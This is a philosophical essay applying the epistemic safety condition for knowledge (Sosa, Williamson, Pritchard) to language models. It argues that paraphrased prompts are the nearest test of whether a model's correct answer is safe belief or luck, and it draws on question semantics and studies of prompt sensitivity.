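# Do language models know what they answer? Paraphrase as the nearest test of safe belief

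## Safe belief and the cases in which one could easily have been wrong

Philosophers have long tried to explain the difference between knowing something and merely being right about it. Someone who guesses the winner of a horse race is right but did not know who would win. Around 2000, several philosophers proposed a condition called safety, under which a person knows something only if they could not easily have been wrong about it. The same problem comes up for language models. A model may answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when someone asks again in slightly different words. If the question could just as easily have been asked in those other words, the correct answer starts to look like a lucky guess.

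### The stopped clock

The standard example of a true belief that falls short of knowledge is a stopped clock, which Bertrand Russell described in 1948. In the version given by *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone looks at a clock that reads noon and believes that it is noon. It is, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and she has a good reason for it, since most clocks are roughly right, yet hardly anyone would say that she knows the time. In *My Philosophical Development*, Russell used the clock to show that defining truth is not enough to define knowledge, because some true beliefs are not knowledge. OpenStax's textbook chapter *Knowledge* pairs the clock with a much older case from the Indian philosopher Dharmakīrti, in which a traveller sees a mirage in a valley and concludes that there is water there.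 There is, but it lies underground where the traveller cannot see it.

Cases like these became a central problem in 1963, when Edmund Gettier used them against the view that knowledge is justified true belief. Duncan Pritchard explains in *Anti-luck epistemology and the Gettier problem* (2015) that a good justification can still leave room for error, so a belief can be justified and true even though its truth has nothing to do with the justification. The woman believes that it is noon because of the position of the clock's hands, which would be the same at any hour of the day.

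A person can know something partly through luck. Pritchard (2013), in *There Cannot Be Lucky Knowledge*, imagines someone who happens to pass a colleague's door just as the colleague, who always speaks the truth, is telling somebody something on the phone. She was lucky to get this evidence, but she still knows what she heard, because given that evidence her belief was not going to be false. The woman at the clock had a different kind of luck, which undermines knowledge, because given how she formed her belief, it was a fluke that it was true.

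### Possible worlds and closeness

Philosophers use possible worlds to say exactly what "could easily have been wrong" means. A possible world is a complete way things might have been, and the actual world is one of them. A world is closer to the actual one the more it resembles it in the respects that matter. A world in which the woman looks up at the clock ten minutes later is very close, while one in which a demon makes her hallucinate clocks is far away. A nearby case is a possible situation similar enough to the actual one that an error in it counts against knowledge in the actual one.

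Closeness is different from probability, which Pritchard illustrates with two examples. Suppose the odds of winning a lottery are about the same as the odds of Pritchard winning Olympic gold in the 100 metres. A world in which your ticket wins is close, because a few coloured balls need only fall a little differently, while a world in which a philosophy professor outruns the best sprinters is remote, because a great deal would have to change. This is meant to explain why you cannot know from the odds alone that your ticket has lost, although you can know it by reading the result in a reliable newspaper, where a misprint may well be more probable than a win. Timothy Williamson, in *Probability and Danger* (2009), likewise holds that safety is modal (it concerns what could have happened) rather than probabilistic, and accepts that people can therefore know some objectively improbable truths.

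Nobody has a precise answer to how similar a possible case must be to the actual one to count as close. Whiting (2018), in *Knowledge, justification, and (a sort of) safe belief*, ranks worlds by similarity in relevant respects and suggests that context settles which are near enough, but leaves open whether that context is the believer's or that of whoever is judging the belief. There may also be more than one kind of closeness. Dutant (2010), in *Two Notions Of Safety*, distinguishes what could have happened in these particular circumstances from what could typically happen. These can differ. For example, a user who always copies questions from a printed list could not easily have typed different words on this occasion, even if most people asking the same thing would have.

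### Three versions of the safety condition

Ernest Sosa states the condition as a conditional about what would be the case: if S were to believe p, p would be true. In symbols, with $B(p)$ for "S believes that p" and the boxed arrow for "if it were the case that …, it would be the case that …":

$$B(p)\ \Box\!\!\rightarrow\ p$$

On David Lewis's theory of such conditionals, one whose two halves are both actually true is itself true, because no world is closer to the actual world than the actual world itself. Every true belief would then be safe, and the condition would exclude none of them. Sosa therefore reads the conditional more strictly, so that p must be true in all the close worlds in which S believes it by the same method. The belief about noon fails this test, because in a close world the woman looks at the same stopped clock at ten past twelve, again believes that it is noon, and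 is wrong.

Williamson's best-known wording, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy from a 2000 book, is "If one knows, one could not easily have been wrong in a similar case". It leads to the same verdict on the clock, since looking at it a little earlier or later is a similar case. But "similar case" is deliberately broader than Sosa's formula. In some of Williamson's formulations, a false belief in the other case counts against knowledge even if its content or grounds are slightly different. Williamson also warns against using the condition as a test, because one may have to decide whether somebody knows before one can say which cases are similar. *Knowledge Under Threat* (2012) leaves him off its list of safety theorists because his condition is intentionally circular. The condition therefore can't be used to work out which prompts count as nearby for a language model.

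Pritchard's version is the most explicit about how close the worlds must be. A belief is safe if and only if it stays true in most nearby worlds, and in all the very close ones, in which the person still forms a belief about the matter in the same way. This allows an occasional error in the less close of the nearby worlds, whereas Sosa and Williamson allow none in any close world. The belief based on the stopped clock is unsafe here too, because it would be false in the very close world where the person looks ten minutes later.

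None of the three requires a true belief in every close world. The woman might have been looking out of the window at noon and formed no belief about the time, and that possibility does not make her actual belief unsafe. Only close worlds in which she believes something false count against her. Safety is also not enough for knowledge. *Knowledge, Safety, and Questions*, a short philosophical paper, describes a prisoner in a maximum-security jail who treats an ordinary coin as an oracle. The coin lands tails, and he concludes that he will still be inside tomorrow night. He will be, and he could not easily have been anywhere else, so the belief is safe, but it is plainly not knowledge. Safety is necessary for knowledge, so failing to meet it rules knowledge out, but meeting it proves rather little.

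### The basis of a belief

The phrase "in the same way" in these definitions refers to the basis of a belief, which is how the person formed it (philosophers also say "method"). For Sosa and Pritchard, only errors on the same basis count. Suppose the woman had looked at a working clock but might easily have asked a passer-by whose watch was an hour slow. She would have been wrong in that nearby case, but on a different basis, so the possible error gives no reason to doubt what she learned from the clock.

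*Dreams and Skeptics* (Sosa 2005) varies Russell's clock to show how much the basis of a belief can matter. The clock runs only for a few seconds at a time and ticks while it runs. Two people may look at the dial at the same moment and form the same true belief about the time, one trusting the clock because it is ticking and the other ready to trust it even if it were silent. Only the first can learn the time from it, because the ticking clock's reliability helps only someone whose belief depends on the ticking. It is notoriously hard to say how finely to divide one basis from another, and this is a serious problem for language models too.

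### Sensitivity, the older rival

Before safety there was sensitivity. Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that S knows p only if, were p false, S would not believe p by the same method:

$$\neg p\ \Box\!\!\rightarrow\ \neg B(p)$$

Applying this means finding the closest world in which p is false and checking what S believes there. The woman's belief based on the stopped clock fails again, because if it had not been noon, the hands would still have pointed to twelve and she would still have believed it was noon.

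The two formulas are contrapositives, meaning that each swaps the two halves of the other and negates both. Contrapositives are equivalent for ordinary "if … then" statements, but this equivalence does not hold for conditionals about what would have happened. In Lewis's example of a party, it can be true that if Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone, and false that if Olga had stayed away, Boris would have stayed away, because he would have gone more readily without her there.

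A belief can meet either condition, safety or sensitivity, without meeting the other. Sosa drops a bag of rubbish down the chute of a high-rise and, in the lift a moment later, believes that the bag is in the basement. Surely he knows it. Yet he would have believed the same thing if the bag had snagged on the way down, so his belief is not sensitive. It is safe, because bags almost never snag. Alvin Goldman gives a case of the opposite kind, in which an unreliable thermometer happens to give Mary's temperature correctly as 38°C. In the closest world where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief, so she passes Nozick's sensitivity test by accident. In another close world she reads the thermometer and believes something false, so her belief is unsafe.

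Sensitivity has another problem, which has probably done more than anything else to move philosophers towards safety. If I have hands, it follows that I am not a handless brain in a vat. But if I were such a brain, I would still believe that I wasn't, so by Nozick's condition I don't know that I'm not one, even though I can know that I have hands. Nozick accepted that people can know something, see what follows from it, and still not know what follows. Most epistemologists are reluctant to accept this. Safety avoids the result provided that I could not easily have been a brain in a vat.

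### What a language model does with a prompt

A language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are often many billions of numbers. Training adjusts the weights on a very large body of text until the model predicts well what comes next. The weights then normally stay fixed while people use the model. The model splits the user's text, called the prompt, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes from them a probability for every token that might follow.

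Decoding is the step that turns those probabilities into an actual answer. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often. Either way the program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation, so the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a product of one factor per token:

$$P(y \mid x)=\prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

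The $x$ in this formula is a string of tokens, not a meaning. Two wordings of one question are different strings, so the model performs a different calculation on each with the same weights and may produce different probabilities. Training brings the results closer together, because writers report mostly the same facts in many different phrasings, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the results will match.

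In an invented example, a model asked "What is the capital of Australia?" gives Canberra a probability of 0.80 and Sydney 0.15. When asked "Which city is Australia's capital?", it gives Canberra 0.40 and Sydney 0.55. If each name is a single token, for simplicity, greedy decoding always produces "Canberra" for the first wording and "Sydney" for the second, although the facts about Australia and the model's weights are the same. Sampling would produce "Sydney" about 15 times in a hundred even with the first wording. By Pritchard's measure of closeness, that error looks close for the same reason that a lottery win does, since each requires only a different random draw. The example assumes greedy decoding from here on, so that any change in the answer comes from the wording.

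Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) describe this kind of case in *Defining Knowledge*, where they observe that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. They also point out that a common test credits a model with knowing a fact if it fills in one such blank correctly. Such a test would credit the invented model with knowing Australia's capital if the tester happened to use the right wording.

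Safety is a condition on beliefs, and it is hard to say whether a language model has any. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) acknowledges that belief is difficult to define for such systems and follows a tradition that measures degrees of belief as probabilities. Fierro and colleagues give a simple definition, on which a model believes p if it gives p high confidence compared with the alternatives, and a stricter one, on which it must also believe whatever follows from p and nothing that contradicts it. "Canberra" at 0.80 plausibly meets the simple definition, while "Sydney" at 0.55 is much more doubtful. The strict definition would be hard for most people to meet, and harder still for a program. The working assumption from here on is that an answer counts as a belief if the model returns it whenever it gets the same prompt. This assumption is open to serious doubt, partly because an answer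 that disappears when the wording changes may never have been a belief, but without some such assumption the safety condition has nothing to apply to.

### What changes when only the wording changes

Rewording a prompt cannot test sensitivity. Nozick's condition concerns what the model would answer if Canberra were not the capital, and rewording the question does not change the capital. The relevant case is a world in which, say, the government had stayed in Melbourne, where it sat until 1927. Books and web pages in that world would name Melbourne as the capital, and a model trained on them would quite possibly answer "Melbourne". The actual model's belief could therefore be sensitive even though its answer changes when the question is rephrased.

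Sosa's formula for safety does not cover the model's error under rewording in the Australian example. In Russell's example, the woman goes on thinking that it is noon while the time changes, but in the Australian example the fact stays the same and the model's answer changes. The formula requires only that the proposition actually believed be true in the close worlds where the model believes it. That proposition is that Canberra is the capital, and it is true in all of them. When rewording leads the model to answer Sydney, the model believes a different proposition, to which the formula does not apply.

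Philosophers first met this problem in mathematics. Pritchard imagines someone who decides by the toss of a coin to believe that 2+2=4. That belief is true in every possible world, but a different toss would have led the person to believe that 2+2=5. Pritchard therefore counts against safety any false belief that the person forms on the same basis in a nearby world, even if it is a belief in a different proposition. Williamson similarly counts false beliefs in related propositions. *Knowledge, Safety, and Questions* objects that "related" is vague here, and proposes that the related propositions are the answers to the same question. A belief is then safe only if its holder could not easily have believed a false answer to the question it answers. We call this question-relative safety.

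Whether a belief is safe depends on which question it is taken to answer. The narrowest candidate, whether p is true, is too narrow. Suppose Sam has a broken calculator that declares every number prime, and Sam happens to enter a prime number. Sam could not easily have believed that this number was not prime, so the belief is safe on the question of whether it is prime. But it is not safe on the wider question of which numbers are prime, because Sam could easily have entered another number and believed something false. *Knowledge, Safety, and Questions* therefore suggests using the question that the belief most saliently answers, and acknowledges that there is not always exactly one.

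The prompt usually supplies the question that a language model answers, and a paraphrase is a prompt that asks for the same information under the same conditions. "Canberra" and "Sydney" are rival answers to "What is the capital of Australia?", so a model that answers "Canberra" to that prompt and "Sydney" to a paraphrase has answered the same question once correctly and once incorrectly. It still needs to be argued that the paraphrase is a nearby case and that the model reaches both answers on the same basis. If both are true, the model's belief that Canberra is the capital fails question-relative safety, at least in any version that tolerates no errors in cases that close.

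## Why paraphrases are taken to be the closest alternative prompts

If a model answers "Canberra" to one wording and "Sydney" to another, its belief is unsafe only if the second wording belongs to a nearby case. Paraphrases are the usual first candidates, and the argument for them has three premises:

1. A nearby case changes as little as possible of what matters to the belief.
2. What matters to a model's answer is the question that the prompt asks.
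3. A paraphrase changes the words of the prompt and keeps the question.

Each of the three premises is defensible, but together they don't quite support the conclusion that paraphrases are the nearest alternatives to the prompt the user typed.

### Testing the premises

The first premise fits the way philosophers ordinarily judge closeness, which, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is relative to the belief, the believer, the time and the method. Suppose someone reads in a newspaper in May 2009 that London will host the 2012 Olympics. In another possible world, the same person reads the same report, but the British economy later collapses and the Games never take place. That world may still count as close in 2009, however different its 2012 is, because the person formed the belief in such a similar way. The equivalent for a language model is to keep the weights, the decoding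 and the facts fixed and change only the prompt.

But safety concerns every case that is near enough, not only the nearest. The woman who looks at the stopped clock at noon would be wrong if she looked one minute later or ten minutes later, and both errors count against the safety of her belief. So even if we proved that paraphrases are the nearest prompts, we still wouldn't know whether they are near enough, and errors on slightly more distant prompts could matter too.

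The second premise depends on the version of safety. Question-relative safety counts only false answers to the same question, but some of Williamson's formulations are wider. In one of the encyclopedia's cases, Pat draws cards from a hat and believes whatever is written on them. The first card says that oranges are fruits, and the second says that America is a province of Australia. On the wider formulations, the second belief counts against the safety of the first, even though they are unrelated. By that standard, a model's wrong answer about Austria might count against its right answer about Australia. The premise also does not account for the fact that a model computes its answer from tokens. A new wording might therefore change the basis of the answer, and then Sosa and Pritchard would not count the error.

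The third premise is true by definition, since a rewording that changes the question is not a paraphrase. In practice, rewordings meant as paraphrases can change the question. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model correctly answered "At which city do the Blue and White Niles meet?" and failed when "geographical location" replaced "city". The expected answer was Khartoum both times, even though a geographical location need not be a city.

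Even if a paraphrase keeps the question exactly the same, the premises imply only that paraphrases are among the closest alternative prompts, not that they are the closest. Running the same prompt again, adding a space or misspelling a word also keeps the question the same.

### Content, form and likelihood

Epistemologists offer little help with ranking these changes. 3:16 AM's *John Hawthorne Maps Out Williamsonian Safety Conditions in Epistemology* recounts the philosopher John Hawthorne's finding that safety theorists mean quite different things by "close": danger, similarity, ease, chance or normality. Hawthorne sees problems with several of these. If every tiny physical chance makes a possibility close, people know almost nothing about the future, because there is always a minute chance of catastrophe. Similarity has a related problem, because very small physical differences can have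 strange results. A world in which Sosa's bag of rubbish never reaches the basement may therefore be extremely similar to this one.

For prompts there are at least three measures to choose from. Nearness by content depends on whether the new prompt asks for the same information under the same conditions. Nearness by form depends on how many characters or tokens change. Nearness by likelihood depends on how easily a real user would have typed the new prompt. Razavi and colleagues combine content with a similarity score. For a prompt $p$ with information need $I_p$, they define the set of alternatives as

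$$\mathcal{P}=\{\,p' \mid \mathrm{Sim}(p,p')>\tau\ \text{ and }\ I_{p'}=I_p\,\}$$

where $\mathrm{Sim}$ is the similarity between the two prompts and $\tau$ is a threshold that the researchers choose. Likelihood plays no part in the definition.

The table below applies all three measures to changes to the question "What is the capital of Australia?". The last column is a rough judgement about an ordinary user who writes in English.

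| Change | New prompt | Content | Characters changed | Would the same user have typed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | What is the capital of Australia? | Same question | 0 | Already did |
| Formatting | What is the capital of Australia ? | Same question | 1 | Easily |
| Typing error | What is the captial of Australia? | Same question | 2 | Easily |
| Paraphrase | Which city is Australia's capital? | Same question | More than half | Easily |
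| Reordered options | … Sydney or Canberra? (originally "Canberra or Sydney?") | Same question | Two words change places | Easily, if the user wrote the options |
| Translation | Quelle est la capitale de l'Australie ? | Same question | About half | Only if the user also writes French |
| Added context | I'm writing a quiz. What is the capital of Australia? | Same question | 20 added | Easily |
| Pressure | I'm sure it's Sydney. What is the capital of Australia? | Same question, with a false claim | 22 added | Easily, if the user believed it |
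| Different question | What is the capital of Austria? | Different | 2 | Only by a slip, or when asking something else |

All but the last of these prompts ask the same question, so content hardly separates them. Ranking them by form gives an order that has little to do with what the user wants to know. The misspelling and the question about Austria are both two characters away from the original. So is "What's the capital of Australia?", which is a paraphrase, if a slight one. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses equally slight paraphrases. It changes "$5" to "5 dollars" in school arithmetic problems and checks whether a model that solved the original still gets the right answer.

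### The rivals to paraphrase

Resampling is the nearest alternative on all three measures, because the prompt does not change. It reveals nothing with greedy decoding, because the model returns the same answer every time. With sampling, a wrong answer on a second run is about as near as an error can be. Testing the nearest cases first therefore means resampling before paraphrasing.

Formatting changes are the next closest in form. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and several open models of the time on 53 tasks. They wrote a grammar that generates formats a user might plausibly choose, varying only details such as spaces, separators, capital letters and item numbering. With ten formats for each task, the median gap between the best and the worst was 7.5 percentage points of accuracy, and for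 one model the gap reached 76 points. One task was to sort passages by the kind of stereotype they contained. Deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised the model's accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%, so at least 78% of its answers changed from wrong to right.

Those models are long out of date, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current ones. In an experiment more relevant to nearness, Sclar and colleagues took sequences of three formats, each one small edit away from the last, and checked whether accuracy rose or fell steadily along the sequence. It did so about a third of the time, as expected if the three scores were in random order. The number of changed characters is therefore a poor guide to which prompts a model will get wrong.

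Typing errors are easy to make and change only a few characters of a prompt. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) imitates them by replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key ("reaspn") or swapping two letters ("porblem"). Such errors can change the prompt more in tokens than in characters, because a misspelling may split a familiar word into several rare tokens. A prompt also becomes less likely as the number of errors grows. People typing hastily commonly misspell 5% of their words, the lowest rate in the study, but few people misspell 30%, the highest.

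Reordering the answer options also leaves the question unchanged, but it matters mostly in multiple-choice tests, where the test's author usually sets the order. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of prompt change in four model families, using greedy decoding. For each question and kind of change, they computed the share of prompts that received the most common answer. On questions with a correct answer, this share averaged 0.485 for reordered options, 0.873 for format changes, and 0.938 for both misspellings and paraphrases.

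The comparison is limited because the paraphrases reworded only the instruction to choose an option, not the question itself. The figure for reordered options may also be too low, because a model that picked the same option under a new letter may have been counted as inconsistent. Kamal and colleagues explain how they converted changed labels back to the original options, but they do not say whether they did the same for reordered options. In any case, these figures measure how often answers change, and a model's failure on a prompt does not make that prompt any nearer to the original or further from it.

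Translating the example into French changes about half of its characters, and translating it into a language with another script would change nearly all of them. How likely a translated prompt is depends on who is asking. Back-translation makes a paraphrase by translating a text into another language and back. The resulting prompt is in English again, but its meaning may have changed. According to the catalogue of *perturber* (2026), a software service that generates such changes, the meaning drifts more when the intermediate language is more distant from English.

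Context is easy to add to a prompt, and some of it doesn't change the question. If the question is about the capital of Australia, adding "I'm writing a quiz" doesn't change the correct answer, but adding "It is 1920" does. Even irrelevant context can affect a model's answer. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) cites earlier research in which irrelevant, stereotyped details about patients misled some models on medical questions but would not have misled a clinician.

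Pressure from the user is a harder case. Adding "I'm sure it's Sydney" does not change the question, and people often say such things. But it also gives the model false testimony, as the passer-by with the slow watch would have given the woman at the working clock. He could have misled her, but that possibility did not count against what she learned from the clock. The same may be true of a model that gives in to a mistaken user, so its error is weak evidence that the answer it gave without pressure was lucky.

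Paraphrases are tied for the closest alternatives in content, but resampling, formatting changes and most typing errors are closer in form. Paraphrases also rank high in likelihood if their wording is ordinary. They are still a sensible test of safety because they can change a prompt a great deal without changing the question, and because people often ask the same question in different words.

### Could a contrived wording easily have happened?

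Some paraphrases keep a question's meaning but word it oddly. Hardly anyone would type "Of Australia, the capital is which city?", for example. If a model gets only this version wrong, it is debatable whether the error occurs in a nearby case.

An improbable wording can still be a close alternative, just as a lottery win is improbable but close. The Philosophers' Magazine gives the example of an expert who climbs a cliff without ropes and is unlikely to fall, but easily could. Almost any exact sentence is improbable, including the one the user typed, so low probability alone does not make a wording remote.

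On this view, how close an alternative prompt is depends on how much would have to change for the user to write it. An oddly worded prompt seems more like the philosophy professor winning an Olympic sprint than a different draw in the lottery. In one sense very little would have to change, because the user need only press different keys, but the user would also need a reason to write so strangely. A person's choice of words is much less random than a lottery draw.

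How odd a wording is depends on the user. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) replaces "fever" with "pyrexia", a word that a doctor might easily type but most patients would not. Sometimes the original wording is odder than the paraphrase. A test question in the dataset by Razavi and colleagues begins "What American actor and comedian known for playing the role of Newman", and the model correctly answered Wayne Knight. It failed on the rewording, which begins more naturally with "What is the name of the American actor who played Newman".

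When nearness is measured by likelihood, one prompt can be near another without the second being near the first. Someone who writes an awkward sentence could easily have written the plain one, but someone who writes the plain one could not so easily have written the awkward one. Hawthorne notes that normality is also asymmetric, since one situation can be more normal than another without the reverse being true. Counting changed characters cannot capture this asymmetry, because the count is the same in both directions. A failure on the plain wording should therefore count more against a correct answer to the awkward wording than a failure on the awkward wording counts against a correct answer to the plain one.

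*What's Wrong with Modal Conceptions of Luck and Risk* argues that the modal account, which concerns how easily something could happen, does not differ meaningfully from the probabilistic one. If so, a contrived wording matters only as much as people are likely to use it. Any single odd wording is rare, but if a model fails on a large share of them, a user may well use one that causes an error, which is a reason to look at wordings in groups. Modelling paraphrases on real users' prompts keeps a test closer to what could easily happen, while searching for wordings that cause errors moves it further away.

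### Grading support by the alternatives it survives

Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, sort alternative prompts into tiers instead of measuring their distance. They are concerned with advice that nobody can easily check, such as whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn. They draw on the philosopher Keith DeRose's view that a person's epistemic position is stronger if their belief would still match the truth in situations further from the actual one. They deliberately leave undefined which variations are "reasonable", and point out that Sosa and Williamson leave nearness undefined too. Their one restriction is that researchers must decide whether a variation is reasonable without considering whether it changes the recommendation, because otherwise they could dismiss any failure as too remote.

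The first tier repeats the prompt, and the second puts the same decision in another form. The third narrows the context, for example from managers to HR managers, and the fourth broadens it to employees or moves to a related group. A recommendation that changes in either of the first two tiers has no warrant. One that first changes when the context narrows has conditional warrant, and one that changes only in the last tier has basic warrant. A recommendation that stays the same in all four tiers has strong warrant. The tiers are ordered by how much the content changes, so a heavily reworded prompt about managers counts as closer to the original than a prompt with only "HR" added.

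On 100 questions, the number of recommendations with no warrant ranged from 25 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 81 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Recommendations tended to have more warrant on questions where people agreed with one another, and this correlation was statistically significant for six of the seven models. Vardi and Sedoc also checked how much each tier helped to predict this agreement. Restating the decision improved the prediction over repetition alone for six models, and narrowing the context improved it further for four. Broadening the context made no significant difference for any model, although few recommendations depended on that tier.

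These results are only indirect evidence about paraphrases. The second tier allows paraphrases, but the main experiment used reordered options, close substitutions in the context, and inverted questions that ask which option is worse. An inverted question concerns the same decision but calls for the opposite answer, so it is not a paraphrase. The tiers also measure stability, whereas safety concerns false belief. As Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge, a model that sticks to its answers could have strong warrant for every recommendation, including bad ones.

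## When two prompts ask the same question

A paraphrase keeps the question and changes the words, so whether two prompts are paraphrases depends on what a question is. In *Questions*, a handbook chapter on the logic of questions, Groenendijk and Stokhof distinguish three senses of "question": a type of sentence, the act of asking, and the thing asked. Only the thing asked matters for paraphrase. "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Please tell me the capital of Australia" differ in grammar, but a user who types either one wants to know the same thing.

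### Questions as sets of answers

In 1973 the philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed that a question's meaning is the set of its possible answers. "Who is coming for dinner tonight?" might get the reply "Paul is coming", "Only Paul and Nina are coming" or "Some girls from my class are coming". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* points out that Hamblin's theory counts only the first as a possible answer, without giving a clear criterion for excluding the other two. In 1984 Groenendijk and Stokhof mostly solved this problem by counting only complete answers. If Paul and Nina are coming and nobody else is, the complete answer is "Only Paul and Nina are coming".

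An ordinary question has exactly one complete true answer in each possible world, so it sorts the worlds into groups, one for each complete answer. Logicians call this a partition. For "What is the capital of Australia?", one group contains all the worlds where the capital is Canberra, another all the worlds where it is Sydney, and so on. Write $w \sim_Q v$ when the question $Q$ has the same complete true answer in worlds $w$ and $v$. Two questions are then the same if they sort the worlds in the same way:

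$$Q_1 \equiv Q_2 \iff \forall w\,\forall v\,\bigl(w \sim_{Q_1} v \leftrightarrow w \sim_{Q_2} v\bigr)$$

"Which city is Australia's capital?" produces the same groups as the original, so it is the same question. "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" is a different question, because it groups the Sydney worlds with the Melbourne worlds. Shan and ten Cate, in *The Partition Semantics of Questions, Syntactically*, say that one question entails another if settling the first also settles the second. Two questions are equivalent when each entails the other. Settling which city is the capital settles whether it is Canberra, but not the other way round.

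Shared knowledge can make different questions equivalent. If everyone knows that all the people invited to a party are going, and nobody else is, then answering either "Who got invited?" or "Who is going?" also answers the other. "What is Australia's seat of government?" is related to the question about the capital in the same way. Both have the answer Canberra, but the same two questions have different answers for the Netherlands, where the capital is Amsterdam and the government sits in The Hague. They are equivalent for Australia only if one takes it for granted that the Australian government sits in the capital. A model that answers "Canberra" to one and "Sydney" to the other may lack only that piece of background.

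A prompt can also be ambiguous between two questions. The answer to "Does Jones live in Italy, in Spain, or in Germany?" may be yes or no, or it may be the name of a country. "Which of Italy, Spain and Germany does Jones live in?" paraphrases the prompt only on the second reading.

### When the same answers are not enough

Some pairs of questions meet this definition although few people would call them paraphrases. Suppose Ann and Beth play a tennis match. "Who won?" and "Who lost?" sort the worlds identically, because answering one settles the other. A program that compared only the names in a model's answers would find "Ann" and "Beth" and wrongly report a contradiction. Vardi and Sedoc's inverted questions, which ask for the worse of two options, have the same feature.

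Philosophers call a distinction hyperintensional when it separates statements that are necessarily equivalent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) gives a similar pair of statements. A 40% chance of succeeding is a 60% chance of failing, yet people are more inclined to expect success when they read the first version, so human beliefs also depend on how equivalent facts are worded.

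The definition does worst on mathematics. The sum of 16 and 2 is 18 in every possible world, so "What is the sum of 16 and 2?" puts all the worlds into one group. "What is the product of 3 and 6?" and every other arithmetic question do the same, so the definition treats them all as the same question. James Higginbotham and Robert May, whom Shan and ten Cate quote, used the sum and the product to argue for distinguishing questions by linguistic form. Shan and ten Cate point out that going by content alone ignores the work of seeing that two things are equivalent, while going by form alone separates "John is friendly" from "John is not unfriendly".

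Rewording a question can change how much work a model has to do to answer it. "What is 99 × 101?" and "What is 100² − 1?" both have the answer 9,999, but the second leaves little to do except subtract 1 from 10,000. A model that gets the second right and the first wrong may simply be bad at multiplication. Changing "$5" to "5 dollars" in a word problem, as *Fragile Reasoning* does, doesn't make the calculation any easier.

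Questions with the same answers can also differ in their presuppositions. A question presupposes whatever must be true for it to have a correct answer. For example, "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?" presupposes that there was exactly one. *Knowledge, Safety, and Questions* treats the worlds where a presupposition is false as one more group in the partition, so "When did Australia's capital move from Sydney to Canberra?" becomes the same question as "Did Australia's capital ever move from Sydney to Canberra, and if so, when?" The right response to both is that no such move took place, because Sydney was never the capital. But only the first wording presupposes the move, and a model may respond to it with a year. Keeping the conditions the same therefore requires keeping the presuppositions the same.

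### Stricter and looser standards

The logician Alonzo Church set out three standards for when two sentences have strictly the same meaning, and Salmon's *Synonymy* adds a fourth, looser one. All four concern statements, but each suggests a standard for questions.

| Standard | Two sentences mean the same if | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative (0) | swapping words for synonyms turns one into the other | "Chris is a lawyer" and "Chris is an attorney" | "Romeo loves Juliet" and "Juliet is loved by Romeo" |
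| Alternative (1) | they differ at most in synonyms and in how they package the same parts into a predicate | "Ann is tall and Ann is kind" and "Ann is someone who is tall and kind" | "It is raining" and "It is not the case that it is not raining" |
| Alternative (2) | they are logically equivalent | "It is raining" and "It is not the case that it is not raining" | "Water is a compound" and "Gold is an element" |
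| Alternative (3) | they are true in the same possible worlds | "Water is a compound" and "Gold is an element" | "Snow is white" and "Grass is green" |

Alternative (0) is too strict for testing a model, because almost no rewording beyond swapping synonyms would count as a paraphrase. Alternative (3) has the same problem with mathematics as the partition definition. Salmon objects that by this standard all necessary truths are the same proposition, so anyone who believes one of them believes them all.

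Timothy Williamson, the safety theorist, defends Alternative (3). He argues that finer standards add much complication for little benefit, and that when two sentences with the same content affect a thinker differently, we should talk about the sentences themselves. This suits language models fairly well, since rewording a prompt changes the string the model receives. Salmon replies that facts about belief don't reduce to facts about sentences. For example, we can say that Jones believes that water is an element without saying that Jones accepts some English sentence.

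Linguists usually apply a much looser standard than logicians. Gohsen, Hagen and colleagues (2024) note in *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* that paraphrase has no agreed definition, and the definitions in use range from conveying the same meaning to talking about the same situation differently. In *What Is a Paraphrase?*, Bhagat and Hovy (2013) define it as approximately the same meaning in different words, and list 25 kinds of change that can produce it. They deliberately ignore differences of tone and attitude, so "their buses seat 40 students" and "their buses cram in 40 students" count as paraphrases.

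To check the list, two annotators judged whether sentence pairs were paraphrases, with ten pairs for each kind of change. They accepted 95% of the pairs that differed by a synonym, 70% of those that differed in tense, and 30% of those that replaced a device with its operator, as in "The plane took off" and "The pilot took off". These figures are rough because there were so few pairs of each kind.

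Some changes on the list would be useless for testing knowledge. Bhagat and Hovy accept "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" as a paraphrase of "Google bought YouTube", but the corresponding questions can have opposite answers on the same day. They expect the useful kinds of paraphrase to depend on the application.

### Voice, converses and translation

"Who painted *Guernica*?" and "By whom was *Guernica* painted?" differ only in voice, and of the four standards in the table, only Alternative (0) separates them. Bhagat and Hovy say that a change of voice often preserves meaning more strictly than other changes, although their annotators accepted only 85% of the examples. If nothing else in the prompt has changed, a wrong answer to the passive version is therefore about as clear a case as possible of failing on the same question. Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) found this condition hard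 to meet in *Say It Another Way*. When they asked two language models to change only the voice of a sentence, the models often swapped in synonyms, dropped content or left the voice as it was.

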